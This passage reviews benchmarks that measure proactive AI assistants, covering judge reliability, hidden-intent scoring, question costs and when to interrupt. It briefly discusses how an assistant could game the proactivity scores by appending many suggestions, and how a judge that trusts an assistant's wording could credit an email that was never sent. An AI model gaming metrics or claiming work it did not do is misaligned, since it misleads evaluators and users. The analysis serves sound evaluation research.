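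The trained model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it outscored Claude Sonnet 4 on both versions. It is hard to tell whether it learned to anticipate people's needs, because Zhang and colleagues shuffled ETAPP-Hard's 3,200 cases before setting aside 320 for testing. An average test case therefore shares its instruction and key points with 13 or 14 training cases for other users. A model could learn during training which extras earn points for a given instruction, then offer them to a new user without considering whether they fit.

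Rough scores are a bigger problem in training than in testing. A benchmark reports an average over hundreds of cases, so many of the errors cancel out. Training compares individual attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. If the judge consistently overrates one kind of suggestion, the model will learn to make that kind more often.

Zhang and colleagues had fifteen experts compare answers from four systems on 20 ETAPP tasks, without knowing which system had written them. On average, the experts preferred the trained model's answers. They rated relevance to the question, relevance to the user and readability, but not proactivity. Proactivity was the score that rose most for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the study didn't check that gain against human ratings.

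### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Scoring with key points relies on the judge comparing each one with what the assistant did. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues raised doubts that judges do this. They trained a classifier, a simple model that sorts texts into categories, to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone, without the question or the answer. For criteria written by clinicians for medical conversations, its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so guessing would score 0.5 even if one verdict was far more common.

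Some of this has an innocent explanation, which is that some criteria are harder to meet than others. Teachers can often predict which exam questions a class will get wrong before reading any scripts. Similarly, a classifier can learn that a weak medical model often fails to name an exact dose but usually gives sensible general advice. Asgari and colleagues interpret the finding in a similar way, as a sign that the criteria set the standard and the judge mostly applies it.

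Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested whether the judge responded to changes in the answer. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, got both right in only 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. Overall, it passed 59% of the answers that should have passed and 40% of those that should have failed. Both answers in each pair were judged against the same criterion, so difficulty can't explain this result. Some of the generated answers may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them by hand.

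They also kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of answers by one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of answers by another, LLaMA. These low rates don't necessarily mean the judge was wrong, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. If the original is "gives the correct starting dose" and the reversed one is "gives an incorrect starting dose", an answer that mentions no dose should fail both. The results fit this explanation, since the judge failed 82.4% of Gemma's answers under both versions and passed fewer than 1% under both.

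The judge in these experiments was small and the criteria were mostly medical, so its error rates probably don't apply to the stronger judges that assistant benchmarks can use, but the same method can be used to test them. For the music example, a researcher could write one answer that makes the required suggestions and another that leaves them out, then check whether the judge's marks for those points change accordingly. The 96-case comparison with human raters couldn't test this directly, because it compared scores for finished answers without changing one suggestion and keeping everything else the same.

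## Scoring whether an assistant finds needs the user left unstated

Each of ETAPP's key points is a guess about which extras a user would like. A benchmark's author can avoid guessing by inventing the need first. For example, the author might decide that a user wants a fallback for every meal in a meal plan, leave this out of the request, and put evidence of it where the assistant can find it. Because the author invented both the user and the need, there is no doubt that the user wants the fallback, and the judge only has to check whether the assistant found that need.

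Such a test, like a list of key points, gives credit only for help its author thought of. It is also fair only if the assistant could have discovered the need.

### Three ways a need can end

*π-Bench* has 100 tasks, divided equally among five invented users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user's 20 tasks form one history, so files and decisions carry over from session to session. The tasks come from the real work routines of people in these fields. They contain 524 hidden intents, which are requirements missing from the opening request. The assistant can recover these from earlier sessions, from files or by asking the user.

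In one task, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan at 20 to 30 yuan a meal. The researcher doesn't mention weighing 68 kg, trying to gain muscle, or wanting the plan in a table, with nutritional figures and a substitute for each meal. The weight, the goal and a liking for tables and backup options had come up in an earlier session about choosing gear.

GPT-5.4 plays the user and has the list of hidden intents. After each reply, it first checks whether the assistant's words or files already meet any of them, and those intents are labelled "completed". It then checks whether the assistant asked a question aimed at one of the remaining intents. "Would you like a substitute for each meal?" counts, but "Anything else?" doesn't. If the assistant asked such a question, the simulated user answers it and the intent is labelled "inferred", even though the assistant learned it by asking. If not,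 the simulated user states one of the remaining intents, which is labelled "provided". The session continues until every intent has a label and the assistant has given its final reply.

The proactivity score is the share of intents that the user didn't have to volunteer:

proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

Suppose a task has five hidden intents. The assistant completes two, finds one by asking and leaves two for the user to supply. Its score is (2 + 1)/5 = 60%.

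A second formula measures whether the finished work is right:

completeness = checklist items met / all checklist items

The checklists have 678 items. GPT-5.4 judges 510 of them, and programs check the other 168. In a shopping task, for example, a program checks the order record to see whether the assistant bought two of the right product, so the assistant can't pass just by claiming it did.

### High completeness with low proactivity

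The table shows five of the nine models in the May 2026 results. The last column is calculated from the published shares of completed and inferred intents.

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Proactivity, all intents pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% | 61.5% |
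| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 54.2% |

Kimi K2.5 scored within four points of GPT-5.4 on completeness but 24 points below it on proactivity. It could do the work once it knew the requirements, but the user had to supply many more of them than with GPT-5.4. Seed2.0 Pro found more needs than Kimi but completed the work less well. Legal handovers had one of the widest gaps between the two scores, with the models averaging 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the requested document, but they didn't notice missing papers or follow-up steps until the user mentioned them.

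The researchers also tested whether earlier sessions helped. They took 30 tasks, each the last in a chain of two or three related tasks, removed the earlier sessions and reran three of the models. Proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. GPT-5.4's proactivity fell the most, from 78.5% to 64.9%. The models had evidently been using the history to anticipate needs. Completeness fell less because the user stated most of the needs that the models missed without it.

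The three models still averaged about 59% for proactivity without the history. They may have found some needs in files or by asking, but others probably require no knowledge of the user. Almost any careful assistant might put a meal plan in a table and name specific foods, so meeting those needs shows thoroughness more than an understanding of this researcher.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are averaged. The main score averages over tasks, so a task with two hidden intents counts as much as one with ten. GPT-5.4 leads on that score, but if every intent counts equally, Qwen3.6 Plus leads and GPT-5.4 comes third. Neither method is obviously right, since counting every intent equally gives extra weight to the pharmacist, who has 195 of the 524 intents. On the main score, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation of GPT-5.4's score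 over three runs (2.1).

### What the proactivity score leaves out

*π-Bench* gives an assistant the same credit for remembering the researcher's weight as for asking for it again. The paper justifies this on the grounds that both show initiative and that some needs can be settled only by asking. That argument is good when the answer isn't available anywhere else, but weaker when the user gave it last week, because the benchmark is meant to reward saving the user effort.

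The judge also seems to apply the rule unevenly. In the published summaries, two models appear to ask directly for something they should have taken from earlier sessions, but the judge labelled the intents differently. GPT-5.4 had to write a public apology for a company and asked for the approved explanation and compensation. The judge labelled both intents "inferred", and GPT-5.4 scored 100%. Kimi K2.5 was asked for papers on "my research theme" and asked the researcher what the theme was. The judge labelled that intent "provided", and Kimi scored 0%.

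However, equal credit makes little difference to the published ranking. Questions account for only 8% to 12% of intents for any model, and the pooled scores would put all nine models in the same order if asking earned no credit.

The formula has no term for unwanted help, which could matter much more if developers trained assistants to raise this score. An assistant that added recipes, a shopping list and advice on supplements to every meal plan would lose no marks. The judge's instructions also count a proposed next step as a question if it matches a hidden intent, so an assistant could end every reply with ten specific suggestions and earn credit for each match without losing marks for the rest. In their discussion of social impact, the designers warn that an assistant that infers too much may go beyond what the user intended.

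The judge is also instructed to "fully trust" the assistant's wording when deciding whether an intent is complete. In one of the pharmacist's tasks, Kimi K2.5 had to email a request to book a laboratory instrument. It drafted the right details in the chat and asked how to send them, but never sent the email. It scored 42.9% for proactivity and 11.1% for completeness. The completeness score makes the failure clear, whereas the proactivity score alone would have hidden it.

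### One model as user, grader and winner

GPT-5.4 simulates the user, labels the intents and grades the checklists, and it also has the highest proactivity score. If it gives higher grades to answers written in its own style, that bias could account for part of its lead.

The main evidence against this is an audit of 120 runs, sampled evenly across the models. Three human experts disagreed with 1.5% of GPT-5.4's intent labels and 2.7% of the checklist verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with 0.9% of the intent labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 2.1%, and GPT-5.4 itself with 1.8% when it judged the runs again. Such low disagreement makes gross favouritism unlikely.

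A small bias could still determine which model ranks first, because GPT-5.4's lead is about as large as the experts' rate of disagreement. The published audit doesn't break the disagreements down by model, so readers can't tell whether the errors tended to help GPT-5.4. The experts also seem to have reviewed existing labels, and this usually produces more agreement than labelling the runs independently. An audit of finished conversations can't show what would have happened with a different simulated user. Rescoring the models with judges from other companies, as Harfi and colleagues did for a sample of ProactBench, would be a fuller check.

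### Clues inside a conversation

ProactBench gives the assistant no files or earlier sessions, so all the evidence is in the conversation. In one dialogue, a shop worker asks for a one-page summary of eight weeks of cash discrepancies, voided sales and waste. The worker's hidden goal is to ask the manager for more responsibility. Later messages mention a 15-minute meeting with the manager next Wednesday and weekly notes on problems the worker has fixed, which together suggest the goal.

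The benchmark scores replies at selected points, called triggers, of three types:

- **Emergent** triggers come early and depend on one detail. A user asks what belongs in a design review and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. Qwen3.5-397B passed by warning that this might delay the project and suggesting that the client be told. GPT-5.5 earned partial credit for adding a log of unresolved issues.
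- **Critical** triggers come in the middle and require the assistant to combine details. A user who is about to leave for two nights mentions some ripe tomatoes. A reply passes if it recognises that they will spoil while the user is away.
- **Recovery** triggers come after the user has said the task is finished, as in the hatchback example, and call for a new suggestion based on an earlier detail.

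Harfi and colleagues limit the information each model in the test receives. A planner model selects the clues the user will reveal and writes the scoring criteria before the assistant replies, so it can't tailor the criteria to the reply. A second model plays the user in one of 24 communication styles. The planner isn't told which style, so a chatty or hostile manner shouldn't affect the criteria. The assistant receives only the conversation, and the judge receives the conversation, the criteria and the reply.

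The planner reveals at most one main clue per message. If all the clues arrived together, the test would mostly measure whether the assistant could connect facts in a single passage. The separation isn't perfect, because the model that wrote the planner's outline was given the user's style and used it to set how quickly the clues are revealed.

To give 16 models the same test, the researchers first ran 198 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Each model then wrote a new reply at each of the 624 triggers, with the earlier conversation unchanged. This method can't show whether a more proactive assistant would have steered the conversation elsewhere. When GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini in 20 of the conversations, the overall rankings stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but the correlation for recovery triggers was only 0.59.

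### Why assistants do badly after the task is finished

Models that did well earlier in the conversation often failed once the user had finished. The table shows the share of triggers that each of four such models passed.

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
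| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery triggers. Recovery scores were also less closely related to general ability. Their average correlation with six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following was 0.51, compared with 0.80 for emergent triggers and 0.86 for critical ones. The recovery figure is uncertain (95% interval 0.29 to 0.71) because it is based on only 16 models.

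How far back the clue appeared in the conversation doesn't seem to explain the failures. For 15 of the models, there was no clear sign that recovery scores fell when the clue was further back. When GPT-5.5 failed, it usually repeated work it had already delivered (69% of its failures), while Qwen3.5-397B usually signed off with a pleasantry (61%).

A low score does not always mean the assistant did something wrong. Each recovery trigger requires the assistant to add something, even though some users who say they have finished only want a short goodbye. An assistant that correctly judges it has nothing useful to add will still fail.

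Human raters agreed moderately well with the judge. Seventeen raters applied the judge's written criteria to a sample of replies without seeing its scores. Their majority verdict matched the judge's exactly on 29 of the 45 replies with enough ratings, and on only three replies did one verdict pass what the other failed. Weighted kappa was 0.59 overall and 0.79 for recovery. Agreement was far lower than in the audit of π-Bench, although part of the difference may come from asking raters to score the replies themselves.

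Changing the judge had a large effect. GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and judged the replies, and GPT-5.5 came first on recovery. Harfi and colleagues had two other models rejudge the same replies by seven models in 50 conversations. They measured GPT-5.5's lead over the runner-up on recovery, with half a point for partial passes:

| Judge | GPT-5.5's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 |
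| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.5 stayed first but lost most of its lead. Harfi and colleagues think GPT-5.4 may mildly favour the style of its own model family. A far smaller effect would be enough to change which model ranks first in π-Bench.

### Do people prefer the extra help?

Planting a need ensures that the invented user wants help with it, but real people might still find the help tiresome. Harfi and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the scoring criteria and had it rewrite its replies at recovery triggers. Eight raters compared the rewrites with the original replies without knowing which was which.

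The raters preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. They preferred it 70% of the time even when the original had passed. One rater spent a median of only 20 seconds on each comparison and mostly preferred the originals. Without that rater, the overall figure rises to 89.5%.

This is good evidence that the criteria don't merely reward nagging. But the raters had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", so the question favoured initiative. Asking which reply they would rather receive might have produced a smaller preference. The raters were also reading somebody else's finished conversation, and may have been more patient than a user who wanted to leave. The analysis doesn't adjust for reply length either.

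Harfi and colleagues point out that they tested one model and one type of trigger, with a single sample of each reply. They add that the criteria both gave Gemini instructions and revealed that somebody would score the result.

They conclude that Gemini's weak performance after a finished task is a habit, because it could produce better replies when told to. This goes further than the experiment supports, because the criteria were specific to each conversation and often pointed to the useful detail. A separate analysis found that for about 87% of recovery triggers, the criteria for a pass shared at least two significant words with an earlier message or planned clue. Gemini could evidently write a good suggestion about the hatchback once the criteria drew attention to it. The experiment doesn't show whether it could have picked out the hatchback unaided, which is the harder part of being proactive.

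### Preferences that only a question can uncover

An assistant sometimes has no evidence of a user's preference and has to ask. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases on a simulated Android phone with 23 apps. The simulated user has a detailed profile, which the assistant can't see. The assistant gets a log of the user's past activity, including some irrelevant entries, and can ask the user questions at any time. The simulated user answers from the profile, unlike the one in VitaBench 2.0, which is usually evasive about the preferences being tested.

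In one task, the user asks the assistant to remove the clothes "that I do not like" from a shopping cart. The log contains too little about the user's taste in clothes, so the assistant needs to ask. In the published failure example, the assistant keeps browsing the cart instead of asking.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best results in April 2026. It completed 94.4% of the easy tasks with clear instructions and 70.8% of the hard ones, but only 44.2% of the 86 personalised tasks. Its average score on the personalised tasks was nearly 0.8 out of 1, so it often got most of a task right and missed one requirement. When its failures were classified by hand, 66.7% came from too little clarification, 27.1% from satisfying only some of the user's preferences, and just 4.2% from trouble operating the phone.

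Asking more often doesn't guarantee success, though. Claude asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many but completed only around 30% of the personalised tasks. A question helps only if the assistant needs the answer and then acts on it.

KnowU-Bench also has a score that makes questions costly, which π-Bench lacks. For each task, it is

interaction efficiency = task score / max(number of questions, 1)

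and the benchmark averages this over all the tasks. The first question is free, the second halves the result and the third cuts it to a third. An assistant that guesses and earns a task score of 0.6 keeps all of it. One that asks two questions and gets everything right ends with 1/2 = 0.5, which is lower. Most people would probably answer two quick questions to get the right order, so the penalty looks too steep. The researchers report it alongside the success rate, which still shows that the second assistant did the job properly.

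A program checks facts such as the recipient of a message, and for some tasks a judge also scores how well the result fits the user's preferences. On 26 runs, the combined score was closer than the program's score alone to the average rating from four human experts. The researchers didn't compare the combined score with the judge's score alone, so it isn't clear how much the program contributed.

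### Questions whose benefit comes later

ATRBench, from Wu and colleagues, tests whether an assistant asks questions that are worth asking even though the current task doesn't need the answer, such as one about crowded events.

It gives 20 invented users a total of 284 lasting preferences, which the researchers call standing rules, and links each rule to one later test. The assistant first completes 568 everyday tasks, two for each rule, while the simulated user is available. The simulated user's instructions don't include the rules, so it can't reveal one by accident. Whenever the assistant sends a message, one model decides whether it asks about a lasting preference, and another compares the question with the user's rules. If the question matches a rule, the software supplies the answer for the simulated user to give. Otherwise, the simulated user deflects the question.

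The software then freezes the record of these sessions, and the assistant takes the tests while the user is offline. A program checks whether the assistant's first relevant decision follows the rule. The author specified the correct action in advance, so no language model has to judge the quality of the final decision. Language models still decide which questions match a rule, so their mistakes can affect what the assistant learns.

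The test had four conditions: the assistant received no special instruction, was told it could ask about lasting preferences, had to ask one such question per session, or was given the relevant rule directly. The table shows pass rates for four of the eight models.

| Model | No instruction | Told it could ask | Had to ask | Given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
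| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |

Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro that it could ask produced the largest gain, 11.9 points. Its score was 76.6 points higher when it received the rule, so this recovered 15.5% of the possible improvement. No other model recovered a larger share under either condition.

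One reason is that the models rarely asked questions. Even when told they could, six of the eight asked at most 0.14 relevant questions per session, or about one every seven sessions. When required to ask in every session, seven models did, but only 6.0% to 10.4% of their questions matched one of the user's rules. For Claude Opus 4.7, 22.4% of questions matched a rule when it could decide whether to ask, compared with 8.9% when it had to ask.

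The models were much better at using the answers than at choosing what to ask. The four that learned a reasonable number of rules without being forced to ask had success rates between 78% and 100% on tests of those rules.

The benchmark makes that choice unusually hard. Wu and colleagues generated the everyday tasks without reference to the rules, although 72% of the rules had at least one earlier task involving the same kind of action. A sensible question can also count as a miss. If the assistant asks about food allergies and the benchmark has no rule about them, the simulated user deflects the question, whereas a real person would have an answer that might be useful for years. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of asking depend on each model's assumptions about which preferences are worth asking about. The low match rates therefore probably understate how useful the questions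 would be to real users.

Wu and colleagues' theory defines the value of a questioning strategy as its expected benefit in later tasks minus the burden of the questions. Their benchmark's main score counts only the benefit, and the number of questions is reported separately. An assistant could therefore raise its score with a long questionnaire that many users would resent. Wu and colleagues warn that an assistant trained towards this goal without suitable limits could ask intrusive questions or keep personal information longer than users expect.

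## Scoring when to offer help and when to stay silent

ATRBench's main score doesn't count the burden that the assistant's questions place on the user. Leaving this out matters more when an assistant speaks up unasked, because the user may be busy or may not need help. A test of timing has to count both interruptions and missed chances to help.

### The cost-benefit rule

Suppose a user opens an email that seems to propose a meeting, and the assistant could offer to put it in the calendar. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants this, *B* the benefit of a welcome offer and *C* the cost of an unwelcome one. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of speaking is

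p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero when

p > C / (B + C)

If *B* is 3 and *C* is 1, the assistant should offer help whenever the user is more than 25% likely to want it. If the user is concentrating hard and the penalty for an unwelcome offer (*C*) is 6, the threshold rises to 6/9, or about 67%.

Horvitz derived such a threshold in 1999, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, for LookOut, a Microsoft program that did this with email. ("Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the program can start something.) LookOut estimated *p* with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of the program acting or not and the user wanting help or not. *B* is the value gained by acting rather than not acting when the user wants help, so it includes the harm of a missed opportunity.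 *C* is the value lost by acting when the user doesn't want help.

The threshold for offering help depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that a larger screen lowers it, because an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is looking at. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help is worse for the user then.

LookOut could also ask before acting, which gives two thresholds instead of one. Suppose creating an appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not, while asking first is worth 0.7 or −0.2. Asking is then better than staying silent when *p* is above 0.2/0.9, or 22%, and remains the best choice until *p* reaches 0.8/1.1, or 73%, above which the program should act without asking.

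An offer of help can come too soon, even when the user wants it. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar themselves, and found that they spent more time on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, organises the field around the rule that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm of interrupting. It describes two groups of researchers who hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group worked out the harm of interruptions rigorously but had no assistant that could help much. Since 2024, the other has had capable assistants but has accounted for only parts of that harm, for example with a penalty for false alarms or a measure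 of mental load.

### Two assistants with the same F1

Most tests of timing report F1, which sets no explicit penalty for interrupting needlessly or for missing a chance to help. If 10 of 100 moments warrant help, a cautious assistant that speaks 5 times and is right every time has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. An eager assistant that speaks 20 times and is right 10 times has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both have an F1 of 0.67.

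Suppose each welcome offer adds 1 point and each unwelcome one subtracts *c* points. The cautious assistant scores 5 whatever *c* is, and the eager one scores 10 − 10*c*.

| Cost of an unwelcome offer | Cautious assistant | Eager assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −10 |

The eager assistant is better only when *c* is below 0.5. When *c* is 2, its user would do better to turn it off.

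F1 does contain a price for interruptions, but nobody chose it. Written in counts,

F1 = 2 × right offers / (offers made + moments that warranted one)

One more offer, with probability *p* of being right, adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. It therefore raises F1 only if 2*p* exceeds the current F1, so *p* must be more than half of F1. For an assistant with an F1 of 0.67, that threshold is one in three, which is the cost-benefit threshold for *c* = 0.5. For an assistant at 0.9, it is 0.45, which corresponds to *c* = 0.82. The implied penalty for bothering somebody therefore rises with the assistant's F1, when it ought to depend on the person.

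The formula doesn't count correct silences, so neither score would change if both assistants also stayed silent through 900 more moments that needed no help. Plain accuracy gives correct silences too much weight, so an assistant that never spoke would score 90% on the original 100 moments.

### ProactiveBench and its model of acceptance

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which is now mainly of historical interest but set the pattern for later tests. They recorded people's keyboard, mouse, clipboard and browser activity during coding, writing and daily life, and had a language model turn the logs into short descriptions of events. After each of 233 test events, the assistant either proposes a task or proposes nothing.

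The judge is a small language model trained to predict whether a person would accept the proposal. To get training data, the researchers had nine models write proposals for each event and kept five. Three annotators then decided by majority vote whether to accept or reject each proposal, or to reject all of them because the event called for no help. The judge also assesses silence, which it should accept only when the user needs no help.

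Lu and colleagues compared this judge with untrained ones on 120 cases that people had labelled. The table shows how often GPT-4o and the trained judge matched the human labels.

| Situation | GPT-4o | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed, useful offer | 100% | 100% |
| Help needed, assistant silent | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| No help needed, assistant spoke | 0% | 100% |
| No help needed, assistant silent | 100% | 86.7% |

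GPT-4o approved nearly everything, including every needless offer of help. ETAPP's judge was similarly lenient without key points. The small model also approved most needless offers before it was trained on human verdicts, which raised its F1 from 58.5% to 91.8%. The percentages in the table imply 30 cases of each kind, so the trained judge made ten mistakes, all in cases where the assistant stayed silent. In those cases, the judge had no proposal to examine and had to decide whether the user needed anything. It made no mistakes on the 30 needless offers, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%.

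The labels can also miss needs, because an event counts as needing help only if the annotators accepted at least one of the proposals. If no model proposed help that met the need, the event is labelled as one where the assistant should stay silent.

With this judge, the assistants of 2024 were very talkative. The last column below, calculated from precision, shows how harmful an unwelcome offer can be, relative to the value of a welcome one, before the assistant becomes worse than one that never offers help.

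| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.5% | 37.3% | 31.7% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.3% | 52.2% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 48.2% | 64.6% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-7B after training | 100% | 49.8% | 66.5% | 0.99 |

The top-scoring model, which was trained on ProactiveBench's own data, behaves almost exactly like the eager assistant in the invented example. If an unwelcome offer does as much harm as a welcome one does good, this model is slightly worse than having no assistant. Claude 3 Sonnet had less than a third of GPT-4o's recall and lower precision, so its silence didn't come from good judgement. Typical needless offers were to open a new terminal window when the user had only switched to a code editor, or to go through the user's search history when they opened a browser tab.

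In another experiment, the assistants could make up to three proposals at once, and the set counted as accepted if the judge accepted any of them. GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 52.2% to 78.8%, but this increase can mislead because the score doesn't account for the user having to read up to three suggestions instead of one.

*Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (May 2026) still used the trained judge. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a majority vote of three large models, which agreed with seven volunteers on 89.1% of 229 events (kappa = 0.71). They report an F1 of 86.6% for their own assistant, compared with 66.5% for the top-scoring assistant from 2024. But their figures for the older assistants match the 2024 ones to the second decimal place, so the two scores presumably come from different judges and the 20-point gap means little.

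The comparison with DeepSeek-R1, the model used to train PRISM's assistant, is more informative. Human experts scored both, giving DeepSeek-R1 an F1 of 82.1% and PRISM 84.9%. At the precision the experts measured, PRISM's break-even cost is about 2.8, a real improvement on the assistants of 2024.

PRISM also applies a version of the cost-benefit rule. It estimates separately whether the user needs help and whether they would accept an offer, and speaks only if the probability of acceptance is at least

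cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

In PRISM, the probability of acceptance required before the assistant offers help ranges from the ordinary threshold, when the user certainly needs help, to 1, when they certainly don't. PRISM reasons for longer only when its first estimate is close to the threshold, because more reasoning could then change the decision.

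When Fu and colleagues tested the thresholds without the rest of the system, however, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reached an F1 of 80.7%, while the threshold described above reached 70.3%. They attribute this to poor calibration of the estimates of need, which the rule relies on. When the model put the chance that users needed help at 70%, for example, the actual rate was not 70%. F1 may also be the wrong way to compare the two, since a threshold chosen for one weighting of errors can easily score worse on a measure that weights them differently.

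### Moments when people turned to a chatbot

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the moments when users turned to AI as the moments when they wanted help, so annotators don't have to guess whether someone else wanted help. Its data come from more than 500 hours of volunteers' computer use, recorded with a screenshot every second and divided into 28,528 events. In 7,222 of these, the user was using a chatbot or another AI tool. The benchmark tests whether a model can use the preceding five minutes to recognise when users turned to AI. It also includes similar-looking moments when they didn't.

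Judging from the published scores, the assistant should offer help at half of the test moments and stay silent at the other half. An assistant that always spoke would therefore have an F1 of 66.7%, and most models score barely higher.

| Assistant | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always speaks (calculated) | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 69.5% |
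| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on synthetic activity | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real activity | 74.0% | 78.5% |

Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2 have nearly the same F1, but Qwen would have spoken at about 75% of the moments when the user didn't turn to AI, compared with about 52% for DeepSeek. Qwen also caught more of the right moments to offer help (93% against 81%). On this test, Qwen would be the better choice only if the harm of an unwelcome offer were less than about 0.54 times the benefit of a welcome one.

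An even split between moments that warrant help and moments that don't also makes precision look better than it would be in use. DeepSeek's precision was 60.8%. If only one moment in ten warranted help and DeepSeek's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 15%, meaning roughly one offer in seven would be welcome. That estimate is probably too low, because the researchers deliberately chose confusing moments for the test, and much of a working day is easier to judge.

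Training on 741 examples of real activity helped far more than training on the same number of synthetic ones. One likely reason is that simulated users ask for help at overly regular intervals. Real people turned to AI in bursts, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to ask for help, it spaced its requests much more evenly. Organising a user's past habits into a graph of linked facts also raised average accuracy, from 53.7% to 60.1%.

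Turning to a chatbot is solid evidence that someone wanted help, but not that they would have welcomed an interruption. A student who asks a chatbot to check a paragraph may have preferred to finish writing it first. The measure also misses people who struggled without thinking of AI, even though an assistant might have helped by noticing their need. Most of the volunteers were students, so the results may not apply in an office or at home.

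The timing score counts a well-timed offer as a success even when it is for the wrong kind of help. Without training, the models identified the kind of help the user wanted, such as finding information or writing code, less than 40% of the time.

An assistant has to find something worth mentioning and then decide when to mention it. In a brief review of related tests, Harfi and colleagues describe PROBE (2025), in which the assistant searches a person's stored documents for bottlenecks that the designers know are there. The review also covers PARE-Bench (2026), whose 143 tasks take place in simulated apps that keep their state, so the assistant has to follow what is happening across them.

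### One right moment or several

Calculating F1 requires a rule for matching each offer to a moment when help was needed. Suppose a user must leave at 5.00 for a train, and a reminder at any time from 4.40 to 4.55 would do. If only a reminder at 4.50 counts as correct, an assistant that gives its only reminder at 4.45 is penalised for both a false alarm and a missed need, while an assistant that gives no reminder is penalised only for the missed need.

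*ProActor*, a method for training assistants that schedule tasks, avoids this by labelling the whole period in which help would be useful. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) studies conversations between several people. It keeps the assistant's contribution the same, varies when it appears, and has the participants judge the timing. It accepts that several positions can be suitable, and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a difference in preference, not an error. The participants' judgements are better evidence than an outsider's label, although interrupting a group chat is less disruptive than interrupting an hour of concentrated work.

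Longer periods for offering help need a rule about repetition. If a user gets four reminders between 4.40 and 4.55, one is useful and three are nuisances, so a test that only checks whether it spoke during the period would score the assistant too highly.

### Averages that leave out the silences

*PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests systems meant for robots in shops, restaurants and reception areas. It plays recorded or generated scenes to five commercial services that process live sound and video, and each service must decide whether to speak. In 100 scenes somebody is at risk, such as a child climbing a shelf while the caregiver looks the other way. In another 50, people are going about ordinary business and the system should stay silent.

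A judge scores each spoken warning from 0 to 3, and the mean covers only scenes in which the system spoke. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a system speaks in two of ten scenes and scores 2 and 3. Its mean is a high 2.5, even though it gave no warning to eight people who needed help. Counting each silence as 0 lowers the mean to (2 + 3)/10 = 0.5.

The benchmark reports the speaking rate beside each mean, so readers can make the same correction by multiplying the two. The fourth column below shows the products.

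| System | Spoke when there was a risk | Mean score when it spoke | Mean with silence as 0 | Spoke when it should have been silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 24% | 1.88 | 0.45 | 22% |
| GPT Realtime | 49% | 1.63 | 0.80 | 66% |
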